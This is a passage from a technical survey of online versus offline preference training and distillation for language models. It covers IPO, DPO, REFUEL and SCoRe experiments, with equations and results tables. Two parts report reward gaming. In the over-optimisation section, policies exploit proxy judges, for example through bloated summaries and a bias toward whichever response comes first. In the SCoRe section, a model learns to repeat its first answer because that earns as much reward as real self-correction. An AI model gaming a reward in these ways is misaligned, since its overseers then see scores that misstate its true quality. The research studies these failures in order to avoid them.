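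*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* proposes giving less weight to tokens that come after larger disagreements between student and teacher. The weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t = 1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<H}|A_k|},$$

where $A_k$ is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for token $k$. If a quarter of the total disagreement occurs before a token, its weight is 0.75. With the four-billion-parameter student, this raised AIME accuracy from 42.4% to 49.3% after ten training steps, but only from 48.0% to 49.7% by the end. The change therefore mostly made learning faster.

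Another failure comes from comparing the two models' probabilities on only part of the vocabulary, which many developers do to save computation. They use the $k$ tokens with the highest probabilities under the teacher, and rescale both models' probabilities to sum to one over those tokens. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, show that the resulting loss doesn't measure how much probability the student gives to all the other tokens. Suppose that $k = 2$ and the teacher gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36, while the student gives them 0.06 and 0.04. After rescaling, both models have 0.6 and 0.4, so the loss is zero even though the student generates some other token 90% of the time.

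In one set of experiments, the student model's probability for tokens outside the teacher's top 16 rose steadily during training. The student then sampled such tokens more often and reached texts on which the teacher was also less certain, which made the teacher's training signal less reliable. In one run, as this probability rose from near zero to about 0.7, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from above 70% to below 20%. Training on fresh text didn't prevent the drift, because the loss didn't push the student back toward the teacher's preferred tokens.

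Huang and Wei corrected this by treating all the other tokens as one additional token, which raises the loss in the example from zero to 1.76. With a seven-billion-parameter student, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 was 77.9% with the correction and 68.8% without it. A method that needs less computation, because it uses only the token the student sampled, reached 74.6%. The probability outside the top tokens also rose more when they allowed longer answers during training, but longer answers provide more training tokens as well as more opportunity for drift, so either could explain the rise.

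## Experiments that isolate the effect of fresh data

In the retriever and distillation experiments, fresh text came with a list of correct choices or a stronger teacher. Preference training usually has neither, and the judge in an online run is often trained on the same comparisons that an offline run uses. In three studies from 2024 and 2025, researchers tested whether fresh responses still help under those conditions. Fresh responses usually helped, but the researchers disagree about why.

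### A gold judge and a proxy

Asking people to rate every version of a policy during training would be very expensive. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, adapted a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a hidden model stands in for people:

1. Train a large preference model on a public dataset of human comparisons. This is the gold judge, and from here on its preferences count as the truth.
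2. Have the gold judge relabel every pair in the dataset.
3. For offline training, train the policy directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. For online training, fit a smaller preference model, the proxy, to the same relabelled pairs. The policy then generates pairs of responses, and the proxy picks the winners.
5. At intervals, have the gold judge compare the policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline policy.

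The gold judge had 11 billion parameters, while the proxy and the policy had 770 million each. The baseline was demanding because it had trained online with the gold judge itself.

Each saved version of a policy gives one point on a plot, with its KL divergence from the starting model on the horizontal axis and its win rate on the vertical axis. As the policy moves away from the starting model, its win rate first rises and then falls. During the fall, called over-optimisation, training continues to improve the policy's proxy score, or its fit to the stored pairs, while its true quality declines.

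For example, suppose the summaries in a dataset mention one to three facts, and the gold judge prefers those with more. The proxy may learn only that more facts are better. The policy improves at first by adding facts, but it eventually writes summaries with ten, which the proxy scores highly and the gold judge scores poorly because they are bloated. Tang and colleagues encountered a cruder case, in which their proxies favoured whichever response came first. Online training easily exploited this bias until the team scored each pair in both orders.

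Plotting quality against KL divergence is fairer than plotting it against training steps, because a policy with a higher learning rate drifts further in the same number of steps. The plot shows which method gains more quality for the same amount of drift. This comparison doesn't equalise compute, which is higher for online training because it requires sampling and an extra model.

### One loss, two sources of responses

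Tang and colleagues used the loss from identity preference optimisation (IPO) for both kinds of training. Like DPO, it depends on the log-ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The loss for one pair is

$$\Big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)-\tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

DPO's loss always falls as the difference between the log-ratios grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed difference, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. IPO's loss is 0.01 at a difference of 4 and 0.09 at a difference of 8, so training with IPO would reduce a difference of 8 toward 5.

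The offline runs applied this loss to the stored pairs, and the online runs to pairs from the current policy. All runs started from the same model, which had been trained with supervised fine-tuning on both the winning and losing responses from all the datasets. The offline data were therefore close to what the starting model would write.

The offline runs had two advantages. Their labels came directly from the gold judge, while the online runs relied on the less accurate proxy. Tang and colleagues also tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths offline, but only one configuration online.

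Online training still did better than offline training in experiments on four public datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rate was higher on every dataset. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two.

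### Tests of five explanations

One possible explanation is coverage, since an online policy generates more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from an online run, with the proxy's labels. Training a new copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences between computers. They then shuffled the pairs, which keeps the coverage the same but means the model no longer sees each pair at the point in training when it was generated.

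Offline training on the shuffled pairs did little better than offline training on the original dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. Performance fell only when the pairs were thoroughly shuffled. So the timing of the responses matters as well as which responses the data include, though they need not come from exactly the current version of the policy.

Another possibility is that the stored responses were too poor. Tang and colleagues tested this by having the final online policy write both responses in each pair and the gold judge label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, although the policy that wrote them had a very high win rate. In theory, IPO should have improved on the policy that wrote the data, but that result assumes that every response has some chance of appearing in the data. A comparison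 between two excellent summaries shows which is better, but not that both are better than what the starting model usually writes.

The third explanation is that offline policies write worse responses because they are worse at predicting which of two responses the judge prefers. A policy trained with IPO or DPO can make this prediction by picking the response with the higher log-ratio. The proxies reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The proxies were also more accurate on pairs generated during online training, although their accuracy declined as the policy drifted. But offline policies that predicted preferences more accurately didn't write noticeably better responses.

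That result weakens the idea that a policy will write better if it classifies better. The proxy's accuracy may still matter, because the proxy labels all the online data. Testing this would require varying the proxy's accuracy while keeping the rest of the online run the same. The comparison of accuracy also doesn't isolate the effect of how each model was trained, because the proxies read both responses together, while a policy scores them separately.

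Tang and colleagues then replaced IPO with Best-of-2, a simpler loss that does supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Online training kept its advantage except on Chat Arena, where online and offline training were about equal. This time, offline training on the shuffled online pairs performed about as well as online training, so coverage could account for the gap. The importance of timing therefore depends on the loss and may come from how IPO pushes down losing responses.

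Finally, they trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy. Online training still performed best, but on two of the three tasks, larger policies learned much better from the shuffled online pairs and nearly matched online training. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the online advantage in larger models. However, the larger models also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so these differences may not be due to size alone.

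### Better at judging, worse at writing

Offline policies classified the stored pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy by the end of training. Online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, but wrote better responses. Both were trained with the same loss, so this difference came from the data.

An offline policy trains on the same pairs throughout and can gradually learn to classify them. An online policy's pairs change whenever the policy changes, so it has little opportunity to become good at classifying any fixed set, but each update shifts probability between responses it is currently likely to give.

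The probability of the winning responses in the dataset fell in all of Tang and colleagues' runs, most steeply in the offline ones. Offline policies therefore got better at ranking the pairs without becoming more likely to write the winners, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied.

To find out which offline data work best, Tang and colleagues varied which models generated the two responses in each pair. They used the starting model and the online policy at training steps 800 and 4,000. The gold judge labelled every pair.

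| Who wrote the two responses | Expected difference in quality | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model and starting model, approximated by the original dataset | Small | Among the best |
| Starting model and step 800 | Large | Among the best |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Large | Poor |
| Step 4,000 and step 4,000 | Small | Poor |

Datasets helped most when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. A large difference in quality between the two responses wasn't enough if the starting model would rarely have written either. Neither of the two best datasets was consistently ahead of the other. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on pairs close to the starting model produces a solid first improvement, much like the first step of online training. They conclude that offline methods needn't do worse than online ones if developers generate the data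 carefully and keep updating it.

### Summarisation with DPO in both arms

The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used Pythia, a family of open research models, to summarise forum posts. The offline and online runs used the same DPO loss and settings. In the online runs, a reward model chose the best and worst of 25 new summaries of each post. GPT-4o then compared the trained policy's summaries with human-written ones. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

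| Training | 1.4 billion parameters (%) | 2.8 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same number of updates from the same starting model, online DPO was about 6 points ahead of offline DPO at both model sizes. A second offline pass gained much less than an online round. With 600 test prompts, a single run's win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 1.4-point difference between the last two results for the larger model could easily be noise.

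Adding an online round after offline DPO also improved the policy's score on the penalised likelihood objective, which doesn't involve GPT-4o. The gain therefore didn't come only from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

These runs are only loosely "online", because the policy generated all its summaries before the first update. The runs that began from the starting model were strictly offline training on a new dataset. The policy never received feedback on mistakes that appeared only after training had changed it.

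The new dataset contained responses from the starting model, whereas the original human comparisons involved summaries from many different policies. In another test, the starting model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. Offline DPO on these pairs reached 56.8% with the smaller model, compared with 49.7% on the human comparisons. Online DPO from the starting model reached 58.8%, so its lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0.

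This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that data close to the starting model help offline training. GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the final summaries, which may explain part of the rise in the offline score. Fresh data still seemed to help after the first round of training. Adding an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%, but some of this gain may come from the extra updates, since there was no second offline pass for comparison.

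*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also considers several explanations for the online advantage:

- Offline methods may control drift from the reference policy poorly. The results with HyPO already suggested that this isn't the whole explanation. Both kinds of run here also used the same regulariser, but this is weaker evidence, because they applied it to different responses.
- Additional samples may make the best policy easier to find, even if they add no information. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online runs raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% with the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% with the larger one. But the original prompts may already have provided most of this benefit.
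- Reward models may make better use of varied data than policies do. In that case, the narrower dataset labelled by GPT-4o should have reduced the gain from an online round after offline DPO. The gain was 8.4 points, close to the 9.6 points with the human comparisons.
- Reward models may generalise better to new responses. The tests of reward models described earlier support this but don't explain it.

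### The generation-verification gap

A generation-verification gap exists when recognizing a good answer is simpler to learn than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* illustrates this with a maze. A model needs only examples in which routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall beat other routes to learn what counts as success, but it needs information about the right direction in every cell to learn the best policy directly.

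Suppose a maze has 100 cells and the walls are known, but the goal isn't. A learner that first tries to identify the goal has 100 candidates and can calculate the shortest-route policy for each. A learner that chooses one of four directions separately for every cell has $4^{100}$ candidate policies. In bounds like those of Foster and colleagues, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The logarithms are about 4.6 and 139, so learning the policy directly could take about 30 times as much data.

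Online training may benefit in the same way. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well under that rule. This effectively restricts the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO searches all the policies the network can represent.

The equivalence theorems still allow reward models and policies to express the same functions, but one form can be much harder to learn than the other. A reward model scores a finished response. DPO has to learn a probability for each next token, which depends on all the ways the response could continue. If $r(y)$ is the reward of a complete response $y$, and there is no reference policy, the best policy gives token $a$ after text $s$ a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

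$$Q(s,a) = \log\sum_{y\,:\,y\text{ begins with }(s,a)} e^{r(y)}.$$

Computing these token values from rewards requires planning over every possible ending. Converting them to a policy then takes only an exponential and a rescaling. DPO learns the token values directly, so it doesn't avoid the difficult first step.

The explanation also assumes that neural networks need less data to learn simpler functions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* supports this with earlier research on deep learning. For summarisation, its evidence comes from varying the size of the reward model. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of several summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. Larger reward models did not improve the results for a small policy. This suggests that judging summaries takes a smaller network than writing them, although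 a shortage of preference data could also explain why larger reward models did no better.

If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging becomes as hard as writing, or writing as simple as judging. One experiment made writing simpler by having models produce two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. Another made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference that the model isn't given. Judging is then no easier than writing, because a model that had the reference could score summaries perfectly but could also copy it to write a perfect one. The table shows the effect of adding an online round after offline DPO in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

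| Task and measure | Offline DPO | With an added online round | Offline DPO, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with human labels, win rate (%) | 49.7 | 59.3 | 52.2 |
| Summaries with GPT-4o labels, win rate (%) | 56.8 | 65.2 | – |
| Two-word summaries, win rate (%) | 21.9 | 23.2 | – |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

The online round barely improved the two-word summaries and did not improve the ROUGE-L score, as the hypothesis predicted. The second offline pass raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy had not yet reached the best possible score.

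The results of both tests have other possible explanations. The two-word task changed the prompt, the source of the training pairs and the reference summaries as well as the length. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to give useful feedback. If so, the result shows that fresh samples don't help when the reward model is inaccurate, which would be true whatever causes the online advantage.

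Another test varied the amount of preference data. As the dataset shrank, online DPO from the starting model stayed roughly 10 to 12 points ahead of offline DPO, a larger lead than the 6 points in the main comparison. The hypothesis predicts no gap with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the best policy directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* takes the steady gap as a sign that even the full dataset is far too small for that. A shrinking gap would probably have fit the hypothesis just as well, so this test provides little support for it.

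### Where the best responses lie

Fresh responses help most when the starting model rarely writes the best responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested this by changing which responses counted as good. They also distinguished fresh sampling from a "negative gradient", the part of an update that makes certain responses less likely. Offline DPO has a negative gradient, but supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses doesn't, even if the responses are fresh.

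An invented example with a single decision shows why both can matter. Suppose a prompt has one good response and one bad one, and the starting model gives the good one 5% of the time. If the model writes two responses and a perfect judge picks the better, the winner is good with probability $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%. Supervised fine-tuning on these winners can raise the probability of the good response only to 9.75%, however long it continues. Repeating the process with new pairs sampled from the improved policy each time raises it to about 19%, 34%, 56% and 81% in the next four rounds.

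If the starting model had given the good response 70% of the time, the first round alone would have reached 91%, leaving much less for fresh samples to add. DPO can also exceed 9.75% without new samples, because its loss keeps lowering the probability of the bad response whenever a stored pair contains both the good and the bad one.

In their simplest experiment, Tajwar and colleagues used ten-token responses and a reward they knew exactly. For a fixed total number of samples, drawing small batches often from recent policies worked better than drawing large batches rarely. Samples from older policies did much less harm when the best responses were already common under the starting model.

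They then trained language models on artificial preferences about length, using a reward model learned from comparisons. Each update used 64 responses, and the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time. When it generated 64, every update used responses from the current policy, but when it generated 256, the last of the four updates used responses generated three updates earlier.

| Task | Best responses | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples with PPO |
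|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible, and rare under the starting model | Similar to the starting model's responses | Faster learning and better final responses |
| Mode Length | Close to the average length, and common under the starting model | Similar to the starting model's responses | Little difference |
| Skew Length | As short as possible, and rare under the starting model | 95% artificially shortened, 5% ordinary | Faster learning and better final responses, with larger differences in proxy reward than in Min Length |

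Two other algorithms showed broadly similar patterns, with some unstable runs. Fresher samples also gave higher gold rewards with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions with simulated human preferences. Human raters tend to favour responses much longer than a starting model usually writes, so in practice the best responses may often be ones that the model rarely produces.

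These runs were all online to some degree, so they measure the effect of stale samples rather than the full difference between offline and online training. Reusing samples was less harmful than the results with large batches might suggest. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because it limits the influence of responses that the current policy has moved away from. An algorithm that fine-tuned on the best of several samples did better with two updates than with one, but too many updates made it slower to find better responses.

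Tajwar and colleagues report that methods with either fresh sampling or a negative gradient generally outperformed methods with neither, and that combining the two helped further. They attribute this to the difference between mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives. Supervised fine-tuning is mode-covering because it trains the model to give some probability to every good response in the data. Reinforcement learning and some versions of contrastive training, which compares preferred responses with rejected ones, are mode-seeking and can quickly concentrate probability on a few of the good responses.

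### Response length and compounding error

None of the three studies varied response length alone, so none measures how the online advantage grows with the horizon. Tang and colleagues compared datasets and model sizes. In the experiments of Tajwar and colleagues, the judge rewarded length. The two-word test comes closest, but its prompts, training pairs and references changed along with the length.

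Even a perfectly controlled two-word test would not establish compounding error, because length can also affect coverage, and a shorter response has fewer possible continuations to plan over, which narrows the generation-verification gap. To separate these explanations, one would have to insert mistakes early in a response and measure how much worse offline and online policies do afterwards, with the same prompts and judge.

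Some of the results are difficult to explain by compounding error alone. The advantage in the summarisation experiments appeared after a single batch from the starting model, before training could create any new kind of mistake. That batch did contain the starting model's own mistakes, so covariate shift between the starting model and the policies that wrote the human-labelled summaries may have contributed. In the length experiments, fresher samples helped when the best responses were very short but made little difference when the best responses were of average length. Fresh samples also helped in the ten-token experiment, which averaged a separate reward for each token, so a bad token did not reduce the rewards available for later tokens.

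The shuffling experiment is also some evidence against the idea that offline policies fail because they lack feedback on typical mistakes. The shuffled data included the mistakes from an entire online run, along with the proxy's labels, but training on it with IPO did not match online training. However, a policy trained on shuffled data may make different mistakes from the policy that generated the data, and it would get no feedback on those.

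The models in these experiments were small and are now old. Tang and colleagues used models from Google's T5 family with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, and the Pythia policies had 1.4 billion to 6.9 billion. The main summaries had at most 53 tokens. Current models often write thousands, which gives errors more room to compound, but they may also be better at noticing and correcting their own errors, which would limit the damage. The balance between these effects could therefore be quite different in current models.

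## Experiments on conversations and multi-step tasks

When a language model writes a single response, nothing outside the model reacts until the response is finished. In a conversation, the user answers each reply, and in a software task, a program returns an output or an error message after each command. A mistake changes what the policy sees next. An assistant that misunderstands a request gets a puzzled follow-up question, and an agent that edits the wrong file sees a test fail. Recordings of competent work may contain few such situations. The assistant can still go on to answer the right question, and the agent can restore the file. These settings resemble driving much more closely than writing a short summary does, and the horizon $H$ counts turns or steps instead of tokens.

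### Training only the last turn

Developers often apply single-response methods such as DPO to conversations by treating everything before the final reply as one long prompt. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regressing the Relative Future* that this creates covariate shift. The earlier replies in the prompt came from whichever model or person took part in the recorded conversation, but when the policy is used, it continues from its own earlier replies.

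Suppose that the assistant in the recordings always asks which version of a program the user has, and then gives instructions. Training on the last turn teaches the policy to give good instructions when the user has already stated the version. If the policy doesn't ask in its own conversations, it reaches the last turn without the version, a situation missing from its training data. Last-turn training also never rewards the earlier question, so it doesn't teach the policy to ask. Using histories from the policy's own conversations would fix the mismatch, but rewarding the question also requires training on earlier turns.

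### How REFUEL works

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, does both. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Choose a conversation length $H$ and a turn $h$ within it at random.
2. Let the current policy talk to the user for all $H$ turns.
3. Go back to turn $h$, have the policy write another reply there, and continue that version to the end.
4. Score both complete conversations with a reward model.
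5. After doing this for every prompt in the dataset, update the policy on the differences in score.

Returning to an earlier point is called a reset. With text, this only means giving the model the partial conversation again, while a van can't return to the exact moment before a steering error.

Let $s_h$ be the conversation up to turn $h$, $y$ and $y'$ the two replies, and $R$ and $R'$ the final scores. If $\pi_t$ is the policy that generated the data, the new policy minimises the average of

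$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y\mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s_h)}\right] - (R-R')\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The ideal update multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$ and rescales, where $Q$ is the expected final score if the current policy continues after that reply. As in DPO, comparing two replies cancels the rescaling factor. Nobody knows $Q$, but $R-R'$ equals the difference in $Q$ on average, and a squared loss fits averages.

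Suppose conversations score 0.8 on average when the assistant asks for the version and 0.3 when it guesses. A lucky guess may score higher in a single pair, but over many pairs asking scores 0.5 higher on average. With $\eta = 1$, the update multiplies the probability of asking relative to guessing by about 1.65. The question is thus credited for the better instructions it makes possible three turns later.

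Gao and colleagues prove a bound in terms of the regression's mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the policy's own conversations. Take any comparison policy $\pi^*$ that the training data cover. After $T$ rounds, the expected final reward of the best trained policy is below that of $\pi^*$ by at most on the order of

$$H\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon\,C_y C_s}\right).$$

Here $C_s$ is the largest ratio between $\pi^*$'s and a trained policy's probabilities of reaching the same partial conversation, and $C_y$ is the largest such ratio for a single reply. The bound is linear in $H$ if these ratios are fixed, but $C_s$ can grow with the number of turns. If $\pi^*$ can be twice as likely as a trained policy to give a reply at every turn, $\sqrt{C_s C_y}$ can reach about 5.7 in a five-turn conversation and 32 in a ten-turn one, so the theorem doesn't rule out errors that grow faster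 than linearly in $H$. It also assumes that training starts from a policy that chooses replies uniformly at random, which is very unlike a language model.

### Win rates turn by turn

Gao and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's conversations with the starting model's on 500 test prompts. The other runs used the DPO and REBEL losses. For a single turn, REBEL's loss is the same as REFUEL's. In the table, "recorded" and "fresh" describe the earlier part of the conversation and the replies compared in training.

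| Loss, history and compared replies | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, recorded history, recorded last replies | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO, recorded history, fresh last replies | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO, fresh history, fresh last replies | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO, recorded history, fresh from a random turn to the end | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
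| REBEL, recorded history, recorded last replies | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| REBEL, recorded history, fresh last replies | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, fresh history, fresh last replies | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, recorded history, fresh from a random turn to the end | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL (two rounds), fresh history, fresh from a random turn to the end | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

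Most of the improvement in last-turn training comes from fresh last replies. With the histories unchanged, they raised the mean win rate by 5.9 points with DPO and 4.8 with REBEL. Making the histories fresh too added another 2.0 and 2.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore does not depend on the policy's earlier turns, and it probably has the same causes as the online advantage for single responses.

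Fresh histories do help at later turns, where covariate shift predicts a benefit. REFUEL and the REBEL run that starts at a random turn share a loss and both train on the final score, so they differ mainly in whose earlier replies the policy continues from. REFUEL's win rate was 3.1 points lower at turn 1, where there are no earlier replies, about level at turn 2, and 5.0, 6.2 and 4.0 points higher at turns 3, 4 and 5. A win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single difference is decisive, but REFUEL was ahead at each of the last three turns. Five turns are too few to show whether the harm from recorded histories grows faster than the length of the conversation. The starting model's own conversations may also get worse with length, which would hide some of the decline.

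Results were less consistent with a third loss, from the reinforcement learning method RLOO, which scores each sampled reply against the others for the same prompt. Fresh last replies lowered its mean win rate from 46.4% to 44.3%, and fresh histories raised it to 48.0%. Recorded histories with training from a random turn did better, at 50.2%. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that fresh histories consistently do better, although no RLOO run improved much on the starting model.

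In a second experiment, the user's messages were fixed in advance from existing datasets, so the policy's mistakes could affect its own later replies but not the user's. When REBEL was trained on the last turn, fresh histories raised its win rate from 79.6% to 80.2% on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and from 70.4% to 73.4% on UltraInteract. REFUEL reached 82.8% and 79.6% respectively. REBEL with recorded histories and random turns fell to 34.4% on UltraInteract, far below the starting model. Covariate shift alone is unlikely to explain this drop, since the same setup worked well with a simulated user.

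### Learning to correct one's own answers

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied a shorter interaction, in which a model attempts a problem twice. After the first attempt, whether it was right or wrong, the model receives a standard message saying that there might be an error and asking it to fix any it finds.

Kumar and colleagues began with supervised training on recorded corrections, using Gemini 1.5 Flash's attempts at problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. One method, Pair-SFT, matches wrong solutions with right ones to the same problem. Another, STaR, keeps only the corrections in which the model succeeded, trains on them, and repeats the process for three rounds. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right. SCoRe, in the last row, is their own online method.

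| Training | First attempt right (%) | Second attempt right (%) | Wrong, then right (%) | Right, then wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with added right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with added right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

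Pair-SFT mostly taught the model not to change correct answers. The trained model corrected barely more wrong answers than the untrained model did, and with the added examples it corrected none.

To find out why, Kumar and colleagues tested the Pair-SFT model during training on two sets of first attempts, one from the starting model and one from the model at that point in training. The model got better at correcting the starting model's attempts, even slightly on problems it had not trained on, but got worse at correcting its own. This decline is more likely due to covariate shift than to the remaining mistakes being on harder problems, because first-attempt accuracy hardly changed.

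Programming tasks showed a similar split. Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%. On HumanEval, where each model revised its own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points between attempts with Pair-SFT and rose by 12.2 with SCoRe. The two tests aren't exactly comparable, because every program in the repair test was faulty, while on HumanEval the model also had to judge whether its program needed changing.

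Online training did not solve the problem by itself. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded the second attempt, both attempts improved but the difference between them did not increase. The model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as real self-correction, so training did not favour self-correction. They call this "behaviour collapse" and conclude that fresh data can fix the distribution mismatch but does not prevent the collapse.

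SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards a right second attempt while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the starting model's, so the model still has mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$ to the second attempt's reward, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is $\alpha$ for fixing a wrong answer, $-\alpha$ for spoiling a right one, and zero if both attempts are right or both are wrong. The gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus.

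SCoRe's final accuracy on MATH was 10.2 points higher than Pair-SFT's. Of that advantage, 7.6 points came from more accurate first attempts and only 2.6 from better correction. On HumanEval, by contrast, SCoRe's first-attempt score was slightly lower than the untrained model's, but its gain from correction was much larger. SCoRe differs from Pair-SFT in its reward and training objective as well as its data. A narrower change, replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage only, lowered final accuracy from 64.4% to 58.4%.

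### Comparing whole conversations

A rater who sees one reply at a time may undervalue a clarifying question, because its benefit comes later. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) compares complete conversations instead. Its algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), extends self-play to several turns. The policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, a preference model picks the better one, and a second network estimates how much each turn contributed to the result.

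For a policy stored as a table, they prove that the final policy, not just the average over training, approaches the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty. After $t$ rounds, the KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most proportional to $HB^2/t$, where $H$ is the number of turns and $B$ bounds the estimated values. Since $B$ can grow in proportion to $H$, the bound can grow as $H^3$. Like the SPO bound, it measures how fast an idealised optimisation converges and does not account for covariate shift.

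The main experiment trained a small language model to act as a teacher, with a second model as the student and Gemini Ultra as the judge. Some runs learned from judgements of single replies, where the judge had to estimate each reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. Others learned from judgements of whole conversations. RLHF on whole conversations beat RLHF on single replies 54.8% of the time with 770 million parameters and 82.0% of the time with 3 billion. The better of two MTPO variants beat single-reply RLHF 72.3% and 95.1% of the time at those sizes. These results favour judging whole conversations, but Shani and colleagues had no run that trained the teacher only on a fixed set of conversation comparisons, so the results don't show how much fresh conversations contributed.

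*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO to models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code over up to six rounds. The loss excludes the interpreter's output, which the model doesn't control. Training ran for three iterations with new prompts, and about two thirds of the attempts came from the latest policy and a third from the one before. A supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with seven billion parameters improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH. Because these gains are measured against the supervised fine-tuned model, they combine the effects of preference learning and fresh data.

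Xiong and colleagues warn that their loss is biased if the responses from tools or users are random. Running the same code always produces the same output, but a user may respond to the same answer in different ways. One of two conversations may then win because the user happened to be helpful, and the loss would attribute the win to the assistant's replies. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. REFUEL avoids it by starting both continuations at the same turn, changing only the probabilities of the replies at that turn, and fitting the average difference in score.

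### Software agents on states they reach themselves

Software agents work on longer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, an agent must search a code repository, edit files and submit a change that passes hidden tests. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a student model begin a run, which can take up to 80 turns, and have a stronger expert take over at a random point within the first 30. They keep the runs that pass the tests and train the student only on the expert's part. In one run, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without success before the expert took over, found it and fixed it. The student's mistake was easy to repair because it wasted time but left the code intact.

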